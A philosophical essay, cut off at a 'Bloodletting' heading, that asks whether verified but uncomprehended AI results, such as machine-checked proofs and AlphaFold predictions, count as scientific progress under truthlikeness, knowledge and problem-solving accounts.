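# Does AI-generated science that humans cannot understand count as scientific progress?

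## What the question asks, and which results it concerns

Philosophers of science use "scientific progress" for improvement in the content of science, such as the replacement of a theory by a better one. They disagree about what counts as improvement. Some say that science improves by getting closer to the truth. Others say that it improves by adding to knowledge, solving problems, extending what scientists can do, or helping people understand the world. The disagreement now matters in practice because artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce uncomprehended results, meaning proofs, predictions and designs that people can check or use although nobody can explain why they hold or work.

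Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, illustrate the difficulty with a thought experiment about an oracle that answers any question correctly. If people ask how to protect themselves from a new virus, it gives them a vaccine that works. It can also prove a conjecture that has defeated mathematicians for decades, in a form that a computer can check, or work out the shape of a protein that nobody has observed. It never gives its reasons, and people may be unable to work them out. Heidari and Mohseni think that most people would use the answers, and that they should. But nobody in that world could explain why the vaccine works, or continue the research if the oracle disappeared.

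Heidari and Mohseni argue that a world relying on the oracle would have knowledge but would have lost something that science exists to provide. This already takes a side on what counts as progress, because someone who thinks progress is simply the growth of knowledge could accept every detail of the story and conclude that science has never progressed faster. The oracle's perfect accuracy removes the most obvious complaint about AI results, that they might be wrong, and leaves only the missing explanation to argue about.

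### Progress on a topic

The debate is about cognitive progress, not other improvements to science such as more money or fairer hiring. In *Scientific Progress: Four Accounts*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén illustrates cognitive progress with models of the atom. Dalton took atoms to be indivisible, Thomson put electrons inside them, Rutherford added a nucleus, and Bohr and then Schrödinger revised the model again. At least the first four models are, strictly speaking, false, yet hardly anyone would want to undo any of these changes.

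Philosophers disagree about how broadly to define "cognitive" progress. Dellsén ties it to improvement in theories, hypotheses and other representations of the world. Rowbottom, in *Scientific Progress*, objects that a definition like this builds part of the answer into the question. He prefers Larry Laudan's broader definition, on which cognitive progress is progress with respect to the intellectual aspirations of science. The choice matters for AI because a system that lets chemists make a molecule they could not make before may leave every theory unchanged, and the narrow definition would exclude it from the start. Cognitive progress here therefore covers improvement in what science represents, knows, understands or can do.

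It also helps to ask about one topic at a time. Dellsén's *The Noetic Approach* asks what type of cognitive change with respect to some topic X constitutes a scientific improvement with respect to X. Progress on COVID-19 presumably counts for more than progress on misophonia, an obsessive preoccupation with noises such as chewing, but we can say whether either has occurred without settling how much more. Suppose the oracle reveals the structure of a protein, and biologists then stop learning how to determine structures themselves. Losing that skill may seriously harm science overall, but whether the answer was progress on that protein is a separate question.

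"Progress" is also partly a value word, since it means improvement and not just change. An account of progress therefore has consequences for what scientists should do. Dellsén points out that if an account implies a project would add nothing to progress even if it succeeded, scientists who seek progress should, other things being equal, spend their time elsewhere. A funder choosing between paying for another thousand answers from the oracle and paying a team to explain last year's answers needs some view of what counts as progress.

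One more distinction does much of the work in this debate. A change constitutes progress if it is an improvement regardless of what comes of it later. It promotes progress if it makes later improvement more likely. Rowbottom gives an easy case and a harder one. A large rise in university research funding would probably lead to cognitive progress without itself being any. The scanning electron microscope is less clear: one could argue that its invention constituted progress, by enabling people to do new things, and also promoted it, by leading to new truths. (Not everyone accepts the distinction. Bakshi, in *on scientific progress*, blames it for a problem that all the existing accounts share.)

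The distinction narrows the disagreement about the oracle. If a mathematician studies one of its proofs and discovers the idea behind it, almost everyone would agree that the proof has promoted progress. People disagree about whether the unexplained proof was already progress when it arrived. Heidari and Mohseni call it potential progress until members of the scientific community can explain, criticise and build on it.

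### Four obstacles to understanding

The oracle does not give its reasons, and the story leaves open why people cannot supply them. There are at least four possible obstacles, which discussions of AI in science tend to conflate.

The process that produced the result may be opaque. The standard definition comes from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the steps that bear on whether the output is right. A process that is opaque to one person today may therefore be transparent to someone else, or to the same person next year. Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, essential opacity, which applies when the agent's own nature makes it impossible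 to know all of those elements. He holds that most computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity is better thought of as a matter of degree.

Neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, are a clear example. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) describes a network as containing millions of numerical weights, or trillions in the largest cases, which are adjusted automatically during training. Outside neuroscience, no part of the network explicitly represents a physical quantity such as mass or temperature. Someone who inspects the program to see which patterns it uses will find little besides the weights.

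Another obstacle is that a result may be checkable but unexplained. In July 2026 Anthropic's AI system Claude Fable helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about maps built from polynomials. The conjecture implies, roughly, that if such a map can be reversed near every point, it can be reversed everywhere. The counterexample is a formula in three variables that fits on a few lines. A short calculation shows that the map can be reversed near every point but sends three different points to the same place, so it cannot be reversed everywhere. The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that the verification is extremely quick but that the formula, presented this way, looks like "a massive miracle" because more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel, and they do.

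Within about a day of the announcement, Tao had written out a geometric explanation, in which the map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The product is a cubic, and a cubic generally splits into such a pair in three ways, which accounts for the three points. One step still lacked a satisfying geometric reason. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, approached the formula from another direction and could explain which combinations of variables appear in it, but not their coefficients. So explanation is also a matter of degree. None of this work involved looking inside Fable, so people can understand a result even when the process that produced it is opaque.

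A mathematician may follow every line of a proof and learn that the theorem is true without learning why. Unexplained results also predate AI. Heidari and Mohseni note that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a complete account of its mechanism, and still use lithium without one.

Sometimes, though, people don't understand a result only because they haven't had time to study it. In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, many of them with machine-checkable proofs. Some of these may be entirely strange. Others may contain ideas that a specialist could absorb in a month, but there are too many results for specialists to give each one that much time. Heidari and Mohseni expect that if AI output outgrows the human capacity to absorb it, the share of checked results that anyone understands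 will fall. That could happen even if people understand more results each year than the year before.

Finally, a result may be impossible for any human mind to grasp, however long people work on it. The usual example comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn, who, according to an article in The Conversation, believes that the problem of how mind relates to body has a perfectly natural solution that human brains will never find. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) raises the prospect of AI models that predict experiments with extraordinary accuracy but that nobody can truly comprehend. It compares them to chess engines, which players trust because they win, even though the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain their moves.

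However, "no human could grasp it" is ambiguous. *On human cognitive limitations and how to overcome them*, a philosophical preprint, distinguishes representational access, the ability to develop accurate scientific representations of something, from imaginative understanding, which is immediate and intuitive. People might have the first without the second, and a theory that is accurate but impossible to picture is a much milder loss than one nobody can formulate. It is also hard to see how anyone could establish that a result is permanently beyond human understanding, since fifty years of failing to understand it would be equally consistent with a problem that takes sixty years to solve.

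The answer may differ between these cases. An opaque process might not matter once people can explain its output. If people just need more time to understand a result, progress may only be delayed. But if humans can never understand it, it would never count as progress for anyone who thinks progress consists in human understanding. A result can also face several of these obstacles at once, so knowing that nobody understands it may not be enough to decide whether it counts as progress.

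### Verified and understood results

Heidari and Mohseni distinguish verified results from understood ones. A result is verified if someone has checked that it is correct by a method the field accepts, whether the authors' own validation, an independent replication, or a formal proof check. An understood result is a verified result that members of the human community can also explain, defend and contest. No single person has to understand all of it, as long as the understanding is spread among people who can answer for their parts.

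For a short time, the Jacobian counterexample was verified but not explained. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, reports a check of the map in Isabelle, a program that tests proofs step by step. That check verified the result by any reasonable standard. Explaining the result was separate work, prompted by human mathematicians who wanted an explanation.

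Verification does not quite guarantee truth. A successful replication shows that a finding is robust, and a formal check shows that the formal version of a statement follows, assuming the checking program is sound. This gap is usually small, but a verified result can still be very far from understood. The debate centers on results that are verified but not understood.

### Five accounts of progress

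Whether such a result is progress depends on what progress consists in. Philosophers have proposed five main accounts:

- On the truthlikeness account, or semantic account, which Karl Popper proposed and Ilkka Niiniluoto developed, science progresses when it replaces an accepted theory with one that is closer to the whole truth.
- On Alexander Bird's knowledge account, or epistemic account, science progresses when it accumulates knowledge, which requires at least that someone believes a truth and has justification for it.
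- On the problem-solving account of Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan, also called the functional account, science progresses when it leaves fewer, or less important, problems unsolved.
- On the ability account, which Stuart and Winters (2026), in *Learning Curves in Orbit*, drew from interviews with space scientists, science progresses when scientific abilities improve.
- On Dellsén's understanding account, or noetic account, science progresses when public scientific information enables people to form a more accurate or more comprehensive dependency model of a phenomenon, meaning a representation of what it does and does not depend on.

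We need not choose only one of these changes. A pluralist holds that several of them are progress, each in its own right, and Stuart and Winters allow for this view.

### A proof and a predictor

Two cases are difficult for all five accounts. One is the machine-checked proof, which is written in a formal language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. There was no paper, only Lean source code, as Maier (2026) observes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof. A week later mathematicians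 were still struggling to read it, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge guessed that most of its length would turn out to be unnecessary. If he is right, people may simply need time to understand it, but otherwise the obstacle is worse. Nobody could tell which was true from Lean's acceptance of the code.

The other case is the accurate black-box predictor, a model that makes correct predictions about nature through an opaque process. The best-known example is AlphaFold 2, a neural network that accurately predicts the shape a protein folds into, for almost all proteins. Buijsman and Durán distinguish between explaining why the network made one prediction rather than another and explaining why the protein folds as it does. A biologist could have either explanation without the other, or neither, and still have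 the predicted shape.

People also have different reasons to trust the proof and the predictor. A proof checker checks every step of any proof it accepts. People test a predictor on cases whose answers they already know, and a good record gives less assurance about a protein that resembles none of those cases.

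## Progress as more truth or more knowledge

Defenders of the truthlikeness and knowledge accounts disagree about luck, evidence and false theories, but neither account requires anyone to understand a result for it to count as progress. A result that nobody understands will often be progress on both accounts. How often depends on what it takes to accept or know a result.

### Closeness to the truth

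Popper thought that scientific theories are very probably false but that science still makes progress. Both views can be true if some false theories are closer to the truth than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), which Oddie and Cevolani revised in 2022, illustrates this with the number of planets. There are eight, so nine and nine billion are both wrong, but nine is closer. A claim can also be true but uninformative, such as the claim that there are zero or more planets. Closeness to the whole truth must therefore depend on both accuracy and content.

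By Popper's own definition, one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has more true consequences and no more false ones, or fewer false consequences and no fewer true ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that this definition never ranks one false theory above another, even though false theories were the ones Popper most wanted to compare. Suppose we hold the false theory that it is not windy today, and we add the truth that it is raining. We gain a true consequence, but we also gain a false one, that it is raining and not windy. Something similar happens with every pair of false theories.

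Tichý, and later Niiniluoto and Oddie, measured how closely the situations a theory allows resemble the actual one. Suppose all that matters about the weather is whether it is hot or cold, rainy or dry, and windy or still. That gives eight possible situations, which philosophers call worlds. The actual weather is hot, rainy and windy.

Theory A is that it is hot, rainy and still. It allows one world, which is wrong about one fact out of three, the wind, so its average error is 1/3. Theory B is only that it is hot or rainy, or both. B is true, but it allows six worlds. One of them is the actual world, three have one fact wrong, and two have two facts wrong. That makes seven errors out of a possible eighteen, so B's average error is 7/18. Since 1/3 is 6/18, the false but detailed theory A is slightly closer to the truth than the true but vague theory B.

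Oddie favours this averaging method. Niiniluoto, who wrote the same encyclopedia's entry on scientific progress (last revised in 2024), favours a different one. He combines the error in the theory's best world with the total error across all the worlds it allows, as a share of the total across all eight. The weight *a* on the best world reflects how much we want to get close to the truth, and the weight *b* on the total reflects how much we want to exclude distant falsehoods. He finds that making *a* twice *b* gives reasonable results in many applications. With *a* at 2/3 and *b* at 1/3, the distances from the truth are as follows.

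| Theory | Average error | Niiniluoto's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hot, rainy and windy (the truth) | 0 | 0 |
| A: hot, rainy and still | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| B: hot or rainy | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| No claim at all | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Cold, dry and still | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Here B beats A, and the order flips back only if *a* is less than one and a half times *b*. So the account alone does not settle whether a precise theory with a small error is better than a cautious true one, and its defenders can disagree about an AI system whose forecasts are very detailed and slightly wrong. But both measures rank A above making no claim at all, so a community can improve on ignorance by adopting a false theory, which is the result Popper needed.

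Miller raised a more troubling objection, that these distances depend on the vocabulary. We could call weather "minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. If the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy, the new vocabulary describes it as hot, minnesotan and arizonan. Someone who thinks it is cold, rainy and windy makes one mistake in the old vocabulary but three in the new one. Someone who thinks it is cold, dry and calm makes three mistakes in the old vocabulary but only one in the new one. One reply is that some vocabularies match the real divisions in nature and others don't. Niiniluoto replies that we should compare theories only as rival answers to the same question, after translating them into a common vocabulary.

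Miller's objection matters for AI because a neural network may track quantities that people have no words for. Anyone judging how close its implicit theory is to the truth would first have to choose a vocabulary, and different choices could give opposite answers. The problem mostly goes away for outputs in terms scientists already use, such as the positions of atoms in a protein.

Nobody can calculate these distances without already knowing the truth, so Niiniluoto distinguishes real progress from estimated progress. A change is real progress if the new theory is closer to the truth, whether or not anyone can tell. It is estimated progress if the new theory has higher expected truthlikeness. A theory's expected truthlikeness is the average of how close it would be to the truth in each way the world might be, weighted by how probable each is given the evidence. The evidence can be misleading,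 so estimated progress may turn out not to be real. Neither definition requires explanation, so an oracle with a good enough record could raise the expected truthlikeness of our theories as effectively as an argument we could follow.

### Accepting a theory that nobody can read

The account applies to theories that a scientific community has accepted. Rowbottom quotes Niiniluoto as holding that beliefs without justification fall outside the scope of scientific progress, since acceptance by scientists presupposes at least tentative support. So a result that nobody understands can be progress only if a community accepts it, and it isn't obvious how a community could do that.

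Often the problem is limited to how a result was reached, because people can understand the result itself. A machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be too long for people to follow, but the hypothesis fits in a sentence. People cannot follow the computation AlphaFold uses to predict a protein's shape, but the prediction is a set of coordinates that a biologist can display on a screen and rotate.

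It would be different if the theory itself were unreadable. Suppose an AI system writes a complete theory of ageing in its own notation, and every prediction anyone extracts from it is correct. Biologists might accept this theory as someone might accept the contents of a sealed envelope from a reliable friend, believing that whatever it contains is true. But if the envelope contains a weather report, this belief does not rule out any kind of weather, and on both measures the person is no closer to the truth about the weather than before. If acceptance means believing a theory's content, then an unreadable theory contributes only the answers that people get out of it.

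Philosophers have proposed more lenient accounts of what it means to accept a theory. Bas van Fraassen holds that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is right about what we can observe. The statistician L. J. Savage held that to accept a hypothesis is to decide to act as if it were true, and engineers could act on an unreadable theory by running it on a computer. However, Niiniluoto connects Savage's view with measuring progress by practical benefits, and anyone who also adopts that measure has given up the truthlikeness account.

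Popper's position was the most permissive. Harris (2021) explains in *Scientific Progress and Collective Attitudes* that Popper located scientific progress in a "third world" of the contents of journals, books and libraries, which need not match anything in anyone's head. On this view, an unreadable theory stored on a server could be progress. Harris points out that this "objective knowledge" is not what philosophers usually mean by knowledge, which requires a mental state.

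Mathematics poses a different problem for a measure that counts possible worlds. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, it is true in every possible world, just as 12 = 12 is, so the measure gives it the same score as making no claim at all. By that standard no theorem would be progress, including the ones people fully understand, which suggests the measure is faulty.

Niiniluoto offered a way to repair the truthlikeness account in his reply to a thought experiment by Rowbottom. Rowbottom imagined physicists who have already found the most truthlike theory possible and who still make progress by deriving predictions from it. Niiniluoto answers that real scientists do not know everything that follows from their theories, so each unknown consequence can be a new question with its own right answer. We can treat the Riemann hypothesis as a yes-or-no question. A community that moves from no answer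 to the right answer has then come closer to the truth.

But this gain comes when the community accepts the right answer, which may be long before anyone proves it. Many number theorists were already confident that the hypothesis was true. If their confidence amounted to acceptance, the proof of November 2026 made them surer of their answer, which is estimated progress, but brought that answer no closer to the truth.

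### Knowledge and lucky beliefs

On the knowledge account, the proof made a much bigger difference. *What is Scientific Progress?* (Bird, 2007) argues that a confident guess that turns out to be right is not knowledge, because it lacks justification. On this account, mathematicians gained knowledge when they could replace their confidence with proof.

Bird follows Timothy Williamson, who takes knowledge to be a basic notion that entails truth, belief and justification but cannot be broken down into simpler parts. Bird doesn't define knowledge as justified true belief because a justified belief can still be true by accident. For example, someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock may have good reason to trust the clock, but does not know the time.

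Bird argues that true belief is not enough for progress. He imagines a community that forms its beliefs by astrology, and whose beliefs all happen to be true. One day a scientist there demonstrates that astrology is unreliable, and everyone abandons the beliefs based on it. If progress were the accumulation of true beliefs, the community would have progressed while it trusted astrology and regressed when it stopped. Bird thinks the community made progress only when it gave up those beliefs.

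Bird's second case involves scientists, so it avoids the obvious objection that people who rely on astrology aren't doing science and so can't make scientific progress. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist René Blondlot believed he had discovered a new kind of radiation, N-rays, based on observations that Bird regards as spurious. N-rays do not exist. But suppose we now discovered something that fits Blondlot's description. His belief, which many French scientists shared, would then have been true. Bird thinks it would still be wrong to call Blondlot's "discovery" progress.

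One of Rowbottom's two replies in *N-rays and the semantic view of scientific progress* (2008) is that Blondlot's belief rested on several false beliefs. Once we count those, a supporter of the truthlikeness account can say that French physics moved further from the truth overall, even if N-rays exist. Bird objected that this changes the view he was criticising, which concerned only the gain in true beliefs. But Gustavo Cevolani and Luca Tambolo pointed out that Bird himself had described that view as allowing for increasing closeness to the truth, which false beliefs can reduce.

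In his other reply, Rowbottom suggests that justification is only a means to progress. Scientists should want evidence because it usually leads to truth, but the improvement is the truth itself. He compares two people who truly believe in N-rays. One has no view about whether there is any evidence for them. The other has a justified belief, but it rests on many false beliefs about the evidence. Rowbottom thinks we would be better off as the first person, even though only the second has justification. He argues in *What scientific progress is not* (2010) that unjustified beliefs can be progressive.

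Bird can accept much of this. He holds that knowledge constitutes progress, which doesn't commit him to saying that adding justification to a belief is always an improvement. The second person in Rowbottom's comparison has justification but arguably no knowledge, because the belief rests on falsehoods.

The matter is hard to settle by intuition. Dellsén reports some evidence that people widely, though not universally, share Bird's judgement about such cases. But he doubts that this should carry much weight, because the debate is about which changes are improvements, not how people use the phrase "scientific progress". People may also refuse to credit Blondlot because they disapprove of how he worked, rather than because they think a lucky truth would be worthless.

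The dispute affects how we should value checking AI results. Suppose an AI system with an undeserved reputation for reliability outputs the claim that a conjecture is true. Mathematicians accept the claim because of that reputation, and a year later a proof checker confirms it. If justification is only a means, the progress came with the output, and the check turned out to be unnecessary. If progress requires knowledge, it came with the check. Rowbottom's view seems plausible when we look back at a single lucky case, but a research community has to choose its methods before it knows which unchecked results are true, so both views favour checking in practice.

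Neither of Bird's cases counts against AI results in general, because both involve weak methods that happened to yield truths. A system that has been right on thousands of test cases is very unlike astrology, even if nobody can see how it works. A later section discusses whether such a record is enough to justify believing the system's next answer.

### Knowing without understanding

People know many things that they cannot explain. A patient can know from a doctor that a vaccine works. Most mathematicians know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, although they have never read Andrew Wiles's proof. Philosophers call this knowledge by testimony. Scientists would have very little scientific knowledge without it, because they can repeat only a tiny fraction of the experiments they rely on.

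With Fermat's Last Theorem, though, some people have read the proof, and everyone else relies on them. When nobody understands a proof, there is no such person to rely on. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has a well-known counterexample to the view that testimony can only pass on knowledge that someone already has. In her example, a creationist biology teacher doesn't believe the theory of evolution but teaches it accurately, and the students come to know something that their teacher doesn't. If Lackey is right, a source can give people knowledge without having that knowledge itself.

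This lets us apply the knowledge account to AI without deciding whether an AI system believes anything. If someone objects that a computer cannot testify, we can compare it to an instrument. People learn the temperature by reading a thermometer, even though the thermometer knows nothing. In either case, the source must be reliable, and the people who use it need good reason to trust it. They must also understand the claim well enough to believe it, which is much easier than understanding why it is true.

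The table sets out what each account requires before an uncomprehended result counts as progress.

| Condition | Truthlikeness account | Knowledge account |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | What the community accepts must move closer to the whole truth | The result must be strictly true |
| Acceptance | The community must accept the result | Someone must believe it |
| Justification | Not for real progress, although people need evidence to estimate it | Yes, and the belief must not be true by luck |
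| A knower | Not on Popper's version | Yes, a person or perhaps a group |
| Understanding why it holds | No | No |

A machine-checked theorem that mathematicians have heard about and believe can meet every condition in both columns. If an AI system proved ten thousand theorems overnight, a checker approved them all, and nobody ever looked at the list, the theorems would be true and the evidence for them excellent, but nobody would accept or believe them. They would count as progress on Popper's version of the truthlikeness account, but not on Niiniluoto's version or on Bird's account, unless a group can know what none of its members believes, which Bird thinks is possible. (The question of whose knowledge counts has its own section.) Heidari and Mohseni's worry about results arriving faster than people can absorb them therefore has some force even if understanding doesn't matter, because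 people need time to learn that a result exists.

The truth condition can also cause trouble on the truthlikeness account. Niiniluoto gives the example of someone who falsely believes that there are either nine or twenty planets, then learns the truth that there are either eight or twenty. This person concludes from the two beliefs that there are twenty, and ends up further from the truth than before. On Niiniluoto's measure, this could not have happened if both beliefs had been true. So a correct answer from an oracle can lead scientists astray if they combine it with a false theory they already hold. An explanation might show them which belief to give up, so understanding could promote progress even if it is not part of what progress is.

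### Trivial truths

Both accounts may count too much as progress. During the 2000s, the divorce rate in Maine fell almost exactly in step with Americans' consumption of margarine. Anyone who looks up the figures can know this, so it adds to progress on the knowledge account. It is also true, so accepting it should bring our theories a little closer to the whole truth. Yet we seem to learn nothing worth knowing about margarine or divorce from it. Dellsén argues against the knowledge account with a similar example, in which births outside Berlin's hospitals rise and fall with the number of storks around the city.

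Bird accepts that such facts are progress, but only very minor progress, because some knowledge matters more than other knowledge. In his lecture *Scientific progress as the accumulation of scientific knowledge*, Bird (2022) argued that biology and astronomy are full of modest contributions, such as cataloguing stars, that bring new knowledge but no new understanding. An entry in a star catalogue explains nothing, but it would be strange to deny that astronomers made progress by compiling catalogues. Niiniluoto agrees that collecting important new data can be progress.

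This is a good reply to a single correlation, but AI makes it harder to defend. A program that compares 10,000 published statistics with one another has about 50 million pairs to check. Many of those pairs will correlate by chance, and each such correlation is a fact that someone could know. If every such fact counts as a little progress, a weekend of computing might produce more progress than a decade of biology. To avoid this conclusion, Bird needs to say that most of these facts have almost no significance, and to explain what makes a fact significant. If significant facts are those that help us explain things or solve problems, then he is judging knowledge by the standards of the rival accounts.

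Niiniluoto's account does slightly better because his measure applies to a particular question. A correlation that answers no question anyone has asked brings no accepted answer closer to the truth. Somebody still has to choose the questions, so a standard is still needed. But the measure separates the correlation between margarine consumption and divorce from the best-known AI examples. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and biologists spent decades trying to work out how particular proteins fold, so the answers are not trivial even if nobody can explain them.

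### Theories that are only approximately true

The knowledge account faces the opposite complaint, that it has trouble with useful theories that are not quite true. Nobody can know a falsehood, so none of the false models of the atom from Dalton's to Bohr's was knowledge, though each improved on the one before. The truthlikeness account can easily count such improvements as progress.

Bird's solution is to change the claim that scientists are said to know. Bohr's theory is false, but the claim that it is approximately true is strictly true, and physicists could know that claim. To explain why Bohr's theory was better than Rutherford's, Bird also needs degrees of approximation, so that physicists can learn that Bohr's theory is true to within a narrower margin.

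In *The Epistemic Mismatch Problem*, Dellsén and Norton grant that such degrees make sense, but object that scientists hardly ever have the beliefs that Bird's solution requires. A physicist would need concepts fine enough to separate one theory's accuracy from the next. The physicist would also have to estimate correctly which degree applied, then form and remember a belief about it, all reliably enough for the belief to be knowledge. Dellsén and Norton quote Niiniluoto's remark that "we don't find A(NEWTON) in the Principia", where A stands for "approximately". Newton could not have put it there if Juha Saatsi is right that physicists could judge how close Newtonian mechanics comes to the truth only once they had general relativity.

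Bird might respond that physicists need only know that the new theory is more accurate than the old one. Dellsén and Norton reply that a theory can be better than its predecessor and still be hopeless, and that scientists predict and explain things using the theory itself, not such comparisons. Another possible response is that anyone who believes a theory outright also believes, by implication, that it is at least roughly true. But this derives a true belief from a false one, as in the case of the stopped clock. One could also say that science as a whole has the required beliefs, but there is no more reason to attribute them to science than to individual physicists.

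Dellsén and Norton also consider two ways to loosen the account. The first drops belief, so that science progresses whenever the community's evidence is strong enough for knowledge of some truth, whether or not anyone believes it. The ten thousand unread theorems would then count as progress. The second counts approximate knowledge, which is roughly a justified belief in a theory that is close to the truth. Dellsén and Norton think either change gives up much of what made the original account attractive, which was the central role it gave to knowledge.

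They concede that scientists sometimes know how accurate their claims are, as when physicists measured the speed of light within smaller and smaller margins of error. AlphaFold's predictions resemble those measurements more than they resemble Bohr's atom. AlphaFold estimates how far parts of each predicted shape may be from their true positions, and researchers can test those estimates against proteins whose shapes they have measured. Where the estimates are reliable, a biologist can know that a predicted shape is correct to within a stated distance without being able to explain why the protein folds that way. This is the sort of approximate claim that Bird's solution needs. The mismatch problem is therefore more serious for Bohr's theory, which physicists understood, than for many predictions that nobody can explain.

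## Progress as solved problems or greater abilities

Physicists could see that Bohr's theory of the atom was better than Rutherford's without estimating how close either came to the truth. Hydrogen gives off light only at certain wavelengths, and Rutherford's theory could not explain why. In Bohr's theory, an electron can gain or lose energy only in fixed amounts, each of which corresponds to a wavelength. On the problem-solving account, Bohr's theory was progress because it solved a problem that Rutherford's could not, even though both theories were false.

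On this account, AI-generated science that nobody understands could count as progress, because it can still solve problems. The answer depends partly on what a problem is and who decides when it has been solved, and Kuhn and Laudan had particular ideas about both.

### Who decides what counts as a problem

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought that scientists usually work within a paradigm, a shared framework of assumptions, methods and model solutions that determines which puzzles are worth working on. As the philosopher Yafeng Shan explains in *A New Functional Approach to Scientific Progress* (2019), Kuhn counts a puzzle as solved when its proposed solution is similar enough to one of the paradigm's model solutions. For Kuhn, a science progresses when its community becomes more effective and efficient at solving new problems.

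Kuhn left truth out of his account of progress because concepts change when one paradigm replaces another, and he thought that nobody could then objectively compare the truth of the old and new theories. Dellsén notes that this is awkward for the truthlikeness account, because its measures depend on the vocabulary in which theories are stated. It seems easier to tell whether a community has fewer unsolved problems than before.

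Laudan worked the idea out in more detail. He called the shared framework a research tradition, meaning a set of assumptions about what exists in some domain and how to study it. He held that a theory solves a problem if an approximate statement of the problem follows from the theory. For example, a theory of gravity solves the problem of why heavy objects fall if it implies that they fall at roughly the rate we observe.

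Laudan distinguished empirical problems, which are about anything in the natural world that needs explaining, from conceptual problems, which are about the theories themselves. A theory has a conceptual problem if it contradicts itself, or if it conflicts with another accepted theory or with its research tradition's rules about method. On Laudan's account, we appraise a theory by counting the important empirical problems it solves and weighing them against its conceptual problems and its anomalies, which are observations it fails to fit. In Shan's example, a theory with 50 solved problems and 10 anomalies and conceptual problems does better than one with those numbers reversed.

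Laudan did not require theories to be true, because he thought we could never tell whether they were. Scientists have believed too many false theories for us to be confident about the current ones. He wanted scientists to be able to tell whether they were making progress, and they can at least count the problems they have solved.

### Black boxes and conceptual problems

On this account, AlphaFold was progress as soon as it worked. Biologists already recognised the problem of finding the shape a given protein folds into, and the network gives them the shape.

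Laudan's definition may even be too broad. The predicted shape follows from the network's weights and the protein's sequence. If deriving the shape this way is enough to solve a problem, AlphaFold has also solved the problem of why the protein folds that way, and few biologists would agree. A defender of Laudan can avoid this result because what counts as a solution depends on the standards of the research tradition, and biologists may require the answer to a "why" question to describe a cause.

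The Riemann hypothesis has been a recognised problem since 1859, so a proof of it should count as well, though this is less certain by Kuhn's standard. Every step of the machine-checked proof is a valid inference, as in any other proof. But the proofs that mathematicians teach as models can be followed by a person, and 17 million lines of code are arguably not similar enough to those. Only mathematicians could settle this, because on Kuhn's view there is no standard outside the paradigm.

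Laudan's conceptual problems suggest a different worry, that a theory nobody can interpret may solve empirical problems but create a conceptual problem that offsets the gain. Such a theory need not contradict itself, although nobody could check this by reading it, and it would be hard to tell whether it conflicts with other theories. It is more likely to break a rule about method. If biologists hold that a good theory must identify a mechanism, an uninterpretable network has a conceptual problem in Laudan's sense. It would not have this problem in a tradition that required only accurate forecasts.

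Suppose a network solves 200 important problems about proteins and has 10 anomalies, while a theory that biologists understand solves 20 and has 5. If we treat all problems as equally important and subtract the anomalies, the network scores 190 and the theory scores 15. The theory would score higher only if biologists counted the network's opacity as worse than 175 anomalies.

They might do so, but Laudan's method gives them no way to determine the right number. Shan regards this as a general weakness of the method, because problems vary in importance and there is no obvious common scale for anomalies and conceptual problems. With opacity, even the number of problems is unclear. If biologists count one conceptual problem for the whole network, enough successful predictions will always outweigh it. If they count one for every prediction, those problems could cancel out all of the network's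 successes.

Biologists could also remove the conceptual problem by dropping the rule. On Laudan's account, as Dellsén explains, a community can make progress without a new theory by deciding to accept a solution it once thought inadequate. This is sometimes wise, as it arguably was when physicists stopped demanding a mechanical cause for gravity. But the community itself decides when to relax its standards. If biologists stopped asking for mechanisms just because they had got used to answers without them, Laudan's account would give them no reason to think they had lost anything.

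### Could AI systems have their own research tradition?

So far, AI systems have mostly worked on problems that people gave them. But Laudan defines a research tradition only by its assumptions and methods, without specifying who must hold them. Thousands of AI agents could run experiments in an automated laboratory, share their results, and choose new questions based on each other's reports. They might come to describe cells in terms of entities that no human biologist has a word for, and develop their own standards for a good answer. If acting consistently on an assumption is enough to hold it, these agents would have a research tradition, and any problem they solved by their own standards would be progress within it.

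That progress might be worthless. Suppose the agents spend a year explaining a pattern that comes from a faulty sensor. They have solved one problem after another by their own standards, so on Laudan's account they have made progress. Researchers in a tradition can also do well on this account by choosing easy problems, because they decide what counts as a problem and are judged by how many they leave unsolved.

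We could rule out such a tradition by requiring scientific communities to consist of people. Kuhn and Laudan wrote about human communities, but no others existed then, so this restriction would need a separate argument. It also wouldn't solve the problem of the faulty sensor, because people have had research traditions like that too.

### Bloodletting

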